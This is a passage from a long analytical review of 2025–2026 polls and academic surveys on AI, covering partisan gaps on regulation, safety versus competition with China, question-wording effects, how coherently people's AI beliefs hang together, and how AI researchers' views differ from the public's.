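The three figures are fairly close, but they measure different things. A person can think a disaster is possible without worrying much about it, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" may only have been following the news. People also worry about other dangers. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74 percent), large companies (73 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent). Yet when Navigator Research asked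 people to pick their two greatest concerns, 44 percent chose safety and security and 35 percent chose the economy. The safety and security option covered both online scams and threats to humanity, so it is hard to say which people had in mind.

More people want AI development slowed than stopped. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that the public wants slower development but not a halt. Opinion may be firmer about the most ambitious projects. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

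About two-thirds of respondents support AI regulation in several differently worded polls. In October, Navigator Research reported that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57 percent wanted more. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a September survey that asked 1,074 likely voters to choose between regulating AI and leaving it to the free market. Sixty-four percent chose regulation and 26 percent chose the market.

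### Where the parties agree and where they differ

Several other surveys report answers by party. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) describes a survey of the same size by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a Washington group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers another AIPI question. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) covers a university poll from March. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, includes a national survey of 2,509 adults, who learned about each proposal and considered it before answering.

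The table lists the largest differences first. A minus sign means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

| Answer | Pollster, month in 2026 | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of Trump's handling of AI policy | Not named, September | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% | −36 |
| Wants limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 商傳媒 | 69% | 43% | 26 |
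| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Wants stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 商傳媒 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Wants more regulation | Navigator, October | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| More anxious than hopeful | Navigator, October | Navigator Research | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Wants formal government review before release | AIPI, June | Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 |
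| Puts safety before innovation | Not named, September | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Wants a new federal AI agency | University of Maryland, February | Program for Public Consultation | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Favors regulating AI | Vanderbilt, March | Axios | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Wants a treaty on large-scale AI | University of Maryland, February | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 78% | 4 |
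| Wants mandatory safety tests before release | AIPI, June | Cawley | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The poll in *Trump and AI* has a margin of error of 4 points for the whole sample. If a third of the sample supported each party, the margin on a difference between Democrats and Republicans would be about 8 points, which is larger than the 7-point gap on safety. Although the two parties' supporters gave similar answers about safety, the same respondents differed by 36 points on Trump's handling of AI, a gap too large to be due to chance. Even on that question, party loyalty was weaker than usual. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump as president but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure.

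Restricting data centers is the only policy in the table that most Republicans do not support, but they may still object to having a data center nearby. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll would oppose a new data center in their own community, a share too large to come from Democrats alone.

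Independents' answers also fit poorly with a simple left-right explanation. If support for regulation rose steadily from right to left, independents would probably fall between the two parties. In the Navigator Research poll, 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation, a smaller share than among either Democrats or Republicans. Independents often follow politics less closely, so fewer of them may have had an opinion.

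In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans and Democrats agreed on the importance of human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Ortutay and Sanders report more familiar differences on other priorities, with Republicans caring more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. None of the questions in the table covers who should pay for protecting workers, or whether the government should tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. People who want to protect workers could favor a conservative remedy, such as fewer foreign workers, or a left-wing one, such as public income support, so agreement on the goal tells us little about their views on spending or redistribution.

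### Slowing down or staying ahead of China

Most poll questions about AI safety include no drawback, or only a mild one. The Quinnipiac University Poll did include one when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were in favor and 9 percent against. But 69 percent of the adults polled also said it was important to stay ahead of China. At least 55 percent must have given both answers, since 86 and 69 add up to 155. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear which goal these people would put first.

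The large majority for caution disappeared when the Politico poll asked people to weigh caution against losing to a rival. According to Goddard, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Many, particularly Trump's voters, put a high priority on keeping the lead over China and other countries.

The result suggests a leaning among Trump voters on one question, which is milder than the polarization described in Goddard's headline. These voters are not hostile to rules in general. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, reports that about three in four people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. Only 13 percent wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. A person can consistently want both safety rules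 and an American lead if she expects the rules to cause little delay.

People's answers also depend on what they expect China to do. Two people may fear a runaway AI equally, yet one thinks an American slowdown would reduce the danger while the other thinks a Chinese company would build the dangerous system first. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, rejected the argument and could not see why China's actions obliged the United States to do the same. To learn whether Republicans and Democrats differ in their values or only in their forecasts, pollsters would have to ask what people expect China to do if the United States slows down, and whether they would support a slowdown if China agreed to one too.

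### Which party people trust on AI

Polls differ on which party has the advantage on AI, partly because they give respondents different response options. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a two-point Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed a 13-point Democratic lead among registered voters. Fox News (2026) had called the race close in April.

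| Pollster, month in 2026 | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Rothschild | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Quinnipiac University Poll | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | Labow | 23% | 21% | 56% |

The last column varies far more than the balance between the parties. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and more than half did. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when a respondent volunteered it. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and that roughly three in ten on each side trusted neither.

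Many people who do name a party on AI may be expressing a general preference for that party. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac University Poll nearly matched their 12-point lead in voting intentions for the House. Sixteen percent had no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the six other issues. The New York Times/Siena result doesn't fit this explanation, however, because Republicans trailed on every other issue in that poll, including immigration and the economy. Voters may have associated Republicans with the president's energetic support for AI without having decided whether they liked it. Because such impressions are weak, a small change in the sample or the news could reverse the lead.

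### How wording changes the result

Two well-known surveys of Americans from 2025 got very different results. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement that AI "products and services" bring more benefits than drawbacks, and 42 percent agreed while 41 percent disagreed. Pew asked about people's feelings, and 50 percent said they were concerned while only 10 percent were excited. To explain the difference, the research group Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults in October 2025 for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered.

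Most respondents had thought only about their own use of AI, such as looking things up or saving time at work. Of these, 62 percent said the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. The other 36 percent had considered effects on society, including job losses and surveillance. Only 31 percent of them said the benefits were greater, and 39 percent disagreed. The Ipsos phrase "products and services" probably makes people think of a chatbot, while a question about concern may make them think of AI's effects on the country.

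This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Second Raven did not randomly assign people to think about themselves or society, and some may have come up with reasons after giving their answers. Second Raven also found a 30-point lead in favor of AI, 50 percent to 20 percent, while Ipsos found a one-point lead with the same statement. Differences in the sample or the available answers must therefore also matter.

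Support for halting AI development can depend on which answers a poll offers. In October 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. A year later, the Quinnipiac poll also let people choose a slowdown, and only 30 percent chose a similar halt. Many people who support a pause when a pollster proposes one would probably be satisfied with something less drastic. Opinion is less likely to have softened that much, because alarm grew during the year.

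Naming the government may also affect the difference between the parties. The mandatory safety tests that Cawley describes had the support of 72 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats. When AIPI asked about "the government creating" a formal review process for advanced models, in the question that the Miami Herald quotes, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were in favor. The proposals differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence that some Republicans view safety tests more favorably than the government that would run them.

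### Polls by advocacy groups

Polls sponsored by safety advocates don't consistently show more concern than other polls, though readers have reason to be suspicious because advocates paid for several of the polls that show the broadest agreement. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for an organization that former congressional candidate Alex Bores had launched. Half said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll the same month. AIPI found 68 percent support for formal review, which was also lower than the 86 percent support for independent safety standards in the university-run Quinnipiac poll.

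Sponsors have more influence over the answer options. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred regulatory guardrails and 6 percent preferred no regulation. "Guardrails" is an appealing word, and few people oppose all regulation, whatever the industry. Rasmussen's alternative, letting the free market decide, attracted 26 percent. But neutral pollsters also use the word "guardrails", and in the Quinnipiac University Poll 91 percent of adults considered guardrails for AI important. Wording explains these high figures better than sponsorship does.

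Party differences are harder to judge. The gaps in AIPI's survey of likely voters are mostly five points or less, compared with gaps on regulation of 19 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 13 in the Navigator poll. AIPI asked mainly about specific safeguards, such as a guaranteed off switch, which 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported. The Maryland surveys, which no advocacy group designed, also covered specific measures and found small gaps. The parties' supporters may find it easier to agree on a safeguard than on "regulation", a word that Republicans have heard their leaders criticize for decades. None of these pollsters separated the effect of the type of question from that of a sponsor's wording by asking the same sample both types, with and without that wording.

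### Considered views or easy answers

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that a powerful new technology needs rules. Some people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and many statements about AI sound reasonable. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If everyone rated both statements, at least 21 percent agreed with both. Their answers are consistent, since AI could well do both, but a poll with only one of the statements would have counted them as pessimists or optimists, depending on which it used.

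Automatic agreement can't explain the whole majority for regulation. Respondents to the Rasmussen poll had a respectable alternative with a long history in American politics, and most rejected it. So did most of the Trump voters in Politico's May survey. People also distinguish between uses of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that 商傳媒 reports, 57 percent of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets, while half of respondents to the Navigator Research survey named health and science among the things that made them most hopeful.

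The Maryland researchers provide the best test of whether support lasts once people have thought about it. After learning about the proposals, 85 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in the national sample favored a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules. The Program for Public Consultation then surveyed 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts in May and June. Majorities of both parties favored the agency in every state and district, with Republican support ranging from 66 to 85 percent. This is good evidence that the parties still agree after people receive a short explanation.

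Agreement between Republicans and Democrats in surveys on AI policy is weaker evidence that AI is an unusual issue. The researchers chose policies on which earlier surveys had found agreement, and recruited respondents from panels of people who sign up to take surveys. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) lists 106 policies on many subjects that majorities of both parties supported nationally. Americans evidently agree on many policies when someone describes them without naming the politicians on each side. Many of those subjects have divided Congress for years, so agreement in a survey does not necessarily keep an issue out of party conflict.

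The public seems fairly sure that it wants more control over AI, but much less sure who should exercise it. Although 80 percent of the Maryland sample favored a new federal agency, only 33 percent of people in the Navigator Research poll included such an agency among the three institutions they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 percent. AI companies and an international organization each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted none of the institutions listed.

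### What party percentages can show

Percentages by party measure partisan sorting on one question at a time. They show moderate sorting on data centers and the pace of development, little on safety tests, and a good deal on Trump's performance. All these polls are American, so they can't show whether supporters of left and right parties in other countries divide over AI in the same way. The percentages also provide very little evidence about constraint, because they don't show which answers came from the same people.

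In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation and 43 percent wanted limits on data centers, but these percentages don't show how many wanted both. The share could be anywhere from 4 percent to 43 percent, the latter if every Republican who wanted the limits also wanted stricter regulation. The correlation between the two answers (phi) would be −.92 at the low end and .69 at the high end.

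The party gaps show how much constraint party alone could produce. If the poll had included only Democrats and Republicans, in equal numbers, party would correlate at about .26 with opinions on data centers and .21 with opinions on regulation. Party alone would produce a correlation of only about .05 (.26 × .21) between the two opinions. Any stronger correlation would have to come from something else, such as distrust of AI companies or a general fear of the technology.

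## How the public's beliefs about AI fit together

Several teams have looked for patterns in how the same people answer different questions about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that left-right views had almost no bearing on how people wanted AI regulated. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, concluded that people's beliefs about what AI will do to the economy already follow political lines. These findings can both be right, mainly because the two teams measured politics differently and asked about different aspects of AI.

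### Choosing between rival sets of rules

A conjoint experiment shows what people would choose when they can't have everything. The researcher randomly varies several features of a proposal and asks people to choose between two versions at a time.

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Someone who chose safety rules written by firms over innovation rules written by a government might have cared about the aim or about who wrote the rules. Over about 128,000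 pairs, the other features balance out, so if people choose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the aim must be the reason.

People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. That gap somewhat understates the preference, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, about 61 percent chose safety. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each.

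The safety gap varied widely by country. It was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it could be due to chance. Chinese respondents cared more about who made the rules, preferring governments to firms by 10 points. Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Americans leaned toward government by 3 points and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

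Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw a risk preferred safety by a much wider margin than those who saw an opportunity. The margin was also wider among people who thought the consequences of AI were unpredictable, and among those who expected it to affect them badly.

Left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg measured it with three questions, on whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should make sure everyone is provided for. They had predicted that people on the left would more strongly prefer government rules to rules written by firms. The difference was modest, and ideology did not strongly predict the other two preferences either.

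The evidence on perceived risk is weaker than the rest of the experiment's because Lundgren and Tallberg could randomly assign the proposals but not how risky people thought AI was. Some people may call AI risky because they already favor strict rules, or a general distrust of technology may lead them both to see AI as risky and to favor strict rules.

The link between fear and regulation also looks weak on a simpler measure. Across all seven countries, seeing AI as a risk correlated at only .11 with agreeing that AI requires regulation. The correlation is low partly because the relationship isn't linear. After allowing for country, age, education and other characteristics, people who saw mainly a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation question than people who saw mainly an opportunity. But people who answered "neither" scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw mainly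 an opportunity. Many of them probably had no firm opinion on either question, but the correlation is calculated as if they were halfway between the other two groups.

One older political attitude did extend to opinions about AI. People who wanted their country to cooperate with others, even if it lost some sovereignty, preferred international AI rules, while people who opposed such cooperation had almost no preference. Support for cooperation also correlated at .23 with support for regulation, about twice as strongly as perceived risk did. Some of that correlation may come from a habit of agreeing, since both questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement. That habit is less likely to explain the preference for international rules, because people expressed that preference by choosing between two proposals.

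### Well-off professionals and everyone else

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. This elite consists of people like senior accountants and hospital managers. Hardly any of them will be tech leaders, AI researchers or policymakers, so we can't use the comparison to infer what those groups want.

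Social position matters. The well-off professionals' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. This combination is unusual in American party politics, where enthusiasm for innovation usually goes with suspicion of government.

Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, and it may partly reflect differences between countries. About 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13 percent in the United States, Britain and Germany. Professionals from India and China therefore probably make up a large part of the "elite", and people in those two countries put the least weight on safety whatever their income. The strong Chinese preference for government could similarly explain part of the other result.

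Officeholders' beliefs about AI are closer to the connected belief systems Converse described. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians had different theories of what AI does to firms, consumers and workers, and their policy preferences differed accordingly.

### Four theories of what AI does to work

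That Canadian comparison uses latent class analysis, the method Borwein and colleagues applied to the public. The method assumes that a population contains a few hidden types of people, and that a person's answers to different questions are related only through her type. A computer then looks for the types that best account for the combinations of answers in the data.

Suppose half of a population are optimists, who each have an 80 percent chance of saying that AI will lower prices and, independently, an 80 percent chance of saying that it will raise wages. The other half are pessimists, who have a 20 percent chance of giving each answer, also independently. Half of the whole population gives each answer, so if the answers were unrelated, 25 percent would give both. Instead, 34 percent do, and the two answers correlate at .36. The correlation within each group is zero, so the constraint comes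 entirely from the population containing two types of people.

Borwein and colleagues used a November 2023 YouGov survey of 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians, and kept the 5,027 who answered all the relevant questions. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT showing how an employee might use it to write a press release or answer a customer. They then read about a company that had adopted the technology and answered questions about what would happen to its profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, and its workers, including whether AI would make workers better at their jobs or replace them.

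The analysis in *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) produced four groups. Complementers think AI will help people do their work, while Substituters think it will take the work away. Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects its promoters promise, and Uncertains don't know what to expect.

Substituters were more likely to support restrictions on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), people with more optimistic theories preferred to help workers adapt, for example through retraining, education and support for moving to another industry. These preferences follow fairly directly from the beliefs, since training in how to use AI is little help to someone AI is about to replace.

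The Substituters' list crosses the usual left-right divide. It includes both restricting immigration, mostly a demand of the right, and taxing companies that automate, mostly a demand of the left. Both might protect workers from competition. We would expect this combination if people organized their opinions around the fortunes of a visible group, in this case workers, as some of Converse's voters did with race. It also resembles the outlook of AI populists.

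The four groups do differ politically, however. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, an earlier version of the same research, describes the beliefs as "already aligned with political preferences" and reports that they divided voters along existing party lines. Magistro writes that they also predicted vote choice. Borwein and colleagues formed the groups from people's economic beliefs and then compared them with political preferences, so the alignment doesn't result from how the groups were defined. But it is only a tendency, and every party's supporters may still include many people from each group.

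The direction of the tendency may also have changed since 2023. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, used a conjoint experiment in the same survey to compare AI with moving jobs abroad. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. These are different questions, since a Democrat could prefer AI to offshoring and still want AI to slow down. Still, a party divide from the first year of ChatGPT is a poor guide to the divide now.

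The four groups may not reflect real divisions in the public, because latent class analysis will sort almost any set of answers into types, and the researchers decide how many to keep and what to call them. The labels are loose even within this project. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Skeptics as people without decisive views, which makes them sound much like Uncertains. If that description is more accurate, two of the four groups consist of people whose beliefs about AI have not settled.

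The survey also led people through the consequences of a company's decision one after another, which may have made their answers more consistent than usual, as in McGuire's experiment. Magistro's new project will run four surveys of 2,000 Americans each over eighteen months. If she interviews the same people repeatedly, she can apply Converse's test and see whether people classed as Substituters still fit that category a year later.

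### Fear and voting in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked for structure with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each question is a point and arrows join questions that directly help to predict each other. Two answers can be correlated without an arrow between them if a third answer accounts for the correlation. They found, for example, that people who feared AI would become uncontrollable were more likely to think the European Union's planned AI law too weak, and that people who thought it too weak were more likely to want legal requirements for AI. The diagram has no arrow between fearing uncontrollable AI and wanting legal requirements, because knowing whether someone has that fear adds little to the prediction once you know what they think of the EU law.

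The data came from telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. A computer searched for the set of arrows between them that best fitted people's answers, then repeated the search on 2,000 random resamplings to find out which arrows were reliable. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out arrows from opinions about AI to voting intention, so the direction of any arrow between the two reflects their assumption about which came first.

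Beliefs about AI were closely connected. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64 percent strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23 percent of those who strongly agreed. This fear was also far more common among people who expected AI to spread misinformation. Of those who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, 48 percent thought the EU law was not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly rejected the idea.

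Voting intention contributed 0.1 percent or less to predicting whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, whether they feared losing control of it, and what they thought of the EU law. So these Germans' beliefs about AI showed a good deal of constraint, but their fears hardly differed by party.

Support for having any legal requirements for AI differed by voting intention. It was 94 percent among people who intended to vote for a party on the left, 88 percent among those who intended to vote for one on the right, and 84 percent among everyone else, including non-voters. As with American independents, a lack of interest in politics may explain some of the lower support in this last group.

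The 7-point gap between left and right reflects a weak but not negligible link between political side and support, since the gap could not have been very large with so much agreement. If the two groups were the same size, the correlation between side and support would be about .12, and the highest possible correlation at that level of support would be .31.

Cremaschi and colleagues then built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity. In the first network, an arrow ran directly from voting intention to support for legal requirements, which 95 percent of people on the left and 87 percent on the right favored. The second network had no such arrow, and support depended only on what people thought of the EU law. They concluded that politics influences opinion more among people who see a danger, while optimists judge the content of the policy.

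This is plausible, because someone who is worried about AI has more reason to ask who should do something about it, and left and right have long disagreed about when the state should step in. But the evidence is thin. About a fifth of the sample said that AI was both a risk and an opportunity, and Cremaschi and colleagues put these people in both networks. A missing arrow also means only that the analysis found no reliable link, which does not show that the two groups differ. The 8-point gap among people who saw a risk is hardly larger than the 7-point gap in the whole sample.

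### When an AI question resembles an old argument

Party had a broader influence in a survey about what AI systems should and shouldn't produce. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, questioned 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. They asked how important four things were when people chose an AI service: accuracy; safety, meaning the prevention of illegal, dangerous or harmful output; reducing bias between groups of people; and promoting positive social values by showing society as it might ideally be.

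Supporters of the Democratic Party in the United States and of the Greens in Germany rated all four aims as more important than other people did. People on the left also rated the first three higher, even after accounting for party. The effect of party differed between the countries on only one aim, reducing bias, where it was stronger in Germany.

Respondents in both countries rated each aim on the same seven-point scale and gave accuracy and safety the highest average ratings. Americans rated safety at 5.65 and promoting positive values at 4.55, compared with 5.29 and 4.43 in Germany. Party therefore affected how much importance people gave to aims that, on average, they considered at least somewhat important.

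Parties had already taken positions on this issue that their supporters could adopt. Republican leaders had for years attacked social media moderation as biased against conservatives, and the German Greens had campaigned for stronger rules against online hate speech and misinformation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think these arguments shaped voters' views. They can't establish this from their survey, because people who already care about fairness may choose the Democrats or the Greens for that reason.

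Another of their results fits poorly with the idea of borrowing. Defenders of free speech usually oppose moderation on social media, but the survey's respondents who felt strongly about free speech gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and reducing bias in AI. They may not regard a machine's output as speech, or people who choose high numbers on one scale may also choose them on the next. In either case, many people had not connected the two subjects the way politicians do, much as Converse's voters had not connected school aid and foreign policy.

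### Why the answers about politics differ

The four studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Where and when | Measure of politics | Opinion about AI | Link with politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremaschi and colleagues | Germany, June 2023 | Voting intention | Need for legal requirements | Small |
| Borwein and colleagues | United States and Canada, November 2023 | Political preferences, including vote | AI's effects on firms, consumers and workers | Beliefs follow party lines |
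| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Germany and United States, March 2024 | Party and left-right position | Importance of four aims for AI services | Democrats and Greens rate all four higher |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Seven countries, December 2025 | Views on equality, ownership and welfare | Priorities for regulation | Almost none |

How each team measured politics probably matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about economic principles, while the other three teams asked about parties or votes. A person's party reflects more than her economic views, including her attitudes to immigration and minorities and her trust in particular leaders. If American Republicans and Democrats differ over AI because of what their leaders say, questions about public ownership would capture little of that difference.

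How much party matters also depends on the question. Parties in most countries have not fought over the choice between safety and innovation, but people have heard politicians argue for years about automation taxes, immigration and the moderation of online content. Party should matter more the closer a question about AI comes to one of these subjects, and that is roughly the pattern here.

Combining countries can also hide a link between ideology and views on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's figures for ideology combine seven countries, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample. A moderate link in the United States could fail to show up in the combined figures, particularly if the link ran the other way in another country.

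The survey dates, however, explain little. The latest survey shows the weakest link to politics, but it should show the strongest if the public had been steadily dividing along political lines. The measures differ too much for this to be evidence that politics has become less important.

### How much constraint there is, and on what

Lundgren and Tallberg published the correlations between their background questions, so readers can compare how far ideology and alarm about AI each organize people's opinions. If a single scale of alarm organized them, people who saw AI as a risk should also find its effects unpredictable, want it regulated and have little confidence in technology companies. These four answers form six pairs.

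The strongest correlation, .37, was between seeing a risk and lacking confidence in the companies. Seeing a risk correlated at .21 with finding AI unpredictable, and unpredictability correlated at .27 with lacking confidence. Support for regulation was only weakly related to the other three answers. It correlated at .11 with perceived risk, but people who thought AI unpredictable were very slightly less likely to want regulation, and people who trusted the companies were very slightly more likely to want it. The six correlations average .14, counting those two as negative. The correlations between economic ideology and the same four answers average only .05, even ignoring their direction.

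An average of .14 is low, close to the .12 that Coppock and Green found for questions on the same subject in one of their online samples and about half the .30 they found in the other. Noise probably lowers it, since 39 percent of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding attention check. Combining countries where people use answer scales differently can raise or lower it.

The public's beliefs about AI show some constraint. People's beliefs about what AI will do and whether anyone can control it are moderately related, and perceived risk describes the connection better than left or right does. The German interviews show this most clearly. The connection is weaker between people's fears and the policies they want, partly because so many of those who are not afraid also want regulation. It is stronger for policies that would protect workers' jobs, where Borwein and colleagues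 found that people's theories about AI predicted what they wanted. In Converse's terms, most of this is a narrow belief system, with a few links to older subjects such as immigration and international cooperation.

However, perceived risk may not be wholly separate from politics. *What governs attitudes towards AI* (2022), which includes a survey of 3,524 American adults conducted before ChatGPT's release, found that general risk aversion, skepticism about technology, individualism and egalitarianism all shaped people's attitudes to AI. The last two also help to divide right from left. Someone's alarm about AI could therefore come partly from the same values as her vote, even if she has never heard a politician mention the subject.

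None of these surveys shows dynamic constraint, in which changing one opinion changes others. Nobody has yet made a random half of a sample more afraid of losing control of AI and then checked whether those people also changed their minds about automation taxes or chip exports. Coppock and Green's experiments suggest that they might not, even where the opinions are correlated.

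## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

AI researchers spend their working lives on the subject, so by Converse's reasoning their opinions about AI should be more closely connected to one another (more "constrained") than the public's. Most surveys that compare the two groups show only a difference in average opinion, with researchers far more hopeful about AI than other people. There is less evidence on constraint.

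### Where experts and the public differ

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and separately surveyed 1,013 AI experts based in the United States. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed similar gaps on jobs and trust with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Pew weighted the public's answers to represent all American adults, but says it could not do the same for the experts, so their answers represent only those who replied.

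O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a larger and more international group. In summer 2024 they emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analyzed 4,260 replies. Several questions came from 2023 surveys of the British public, so the comparison is between researchers from many countries and the public in Britain alone. Researchers based in Britain, however, answered much like the rest.

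| Answer | Source | Experts or researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | Wiblin | 25% | 56% |
| Would trust AI with important decisions | Wiblin | 51% | 13% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | O’Donovan and colleagues | 9% | 28% |
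| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | O’Donovan and colleagues | Under 1% | 36% |

Much of the gap between AI scientists and the public concerns AI's benefits. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked American AI scientists to rate the likelihood of ten consequences of AI from 1 to 7, and compared their answers with a 2020 survey of the public. The scientists' average rating for AI strengthening the economy was 5.2, compared with 3.7 for the public. But the two groups nearly agreed on whether AI would give some people too much power (5.2 and 5.1) or displace workers (5.0 and 5.1). Similarly, O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

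Bao and Pew asked different questions about jobs, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Bao asked how likely job losses were. Pew asked how much they worried people, and the public was more than twice as likely as the experts to be highly concerned. A well-paid scientist can expect AI to replace many workers without worrying much about it. The gap between experts and the public can also extend beyond benefits. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, describes the two groups as having divergent views on risk, benefit and value.

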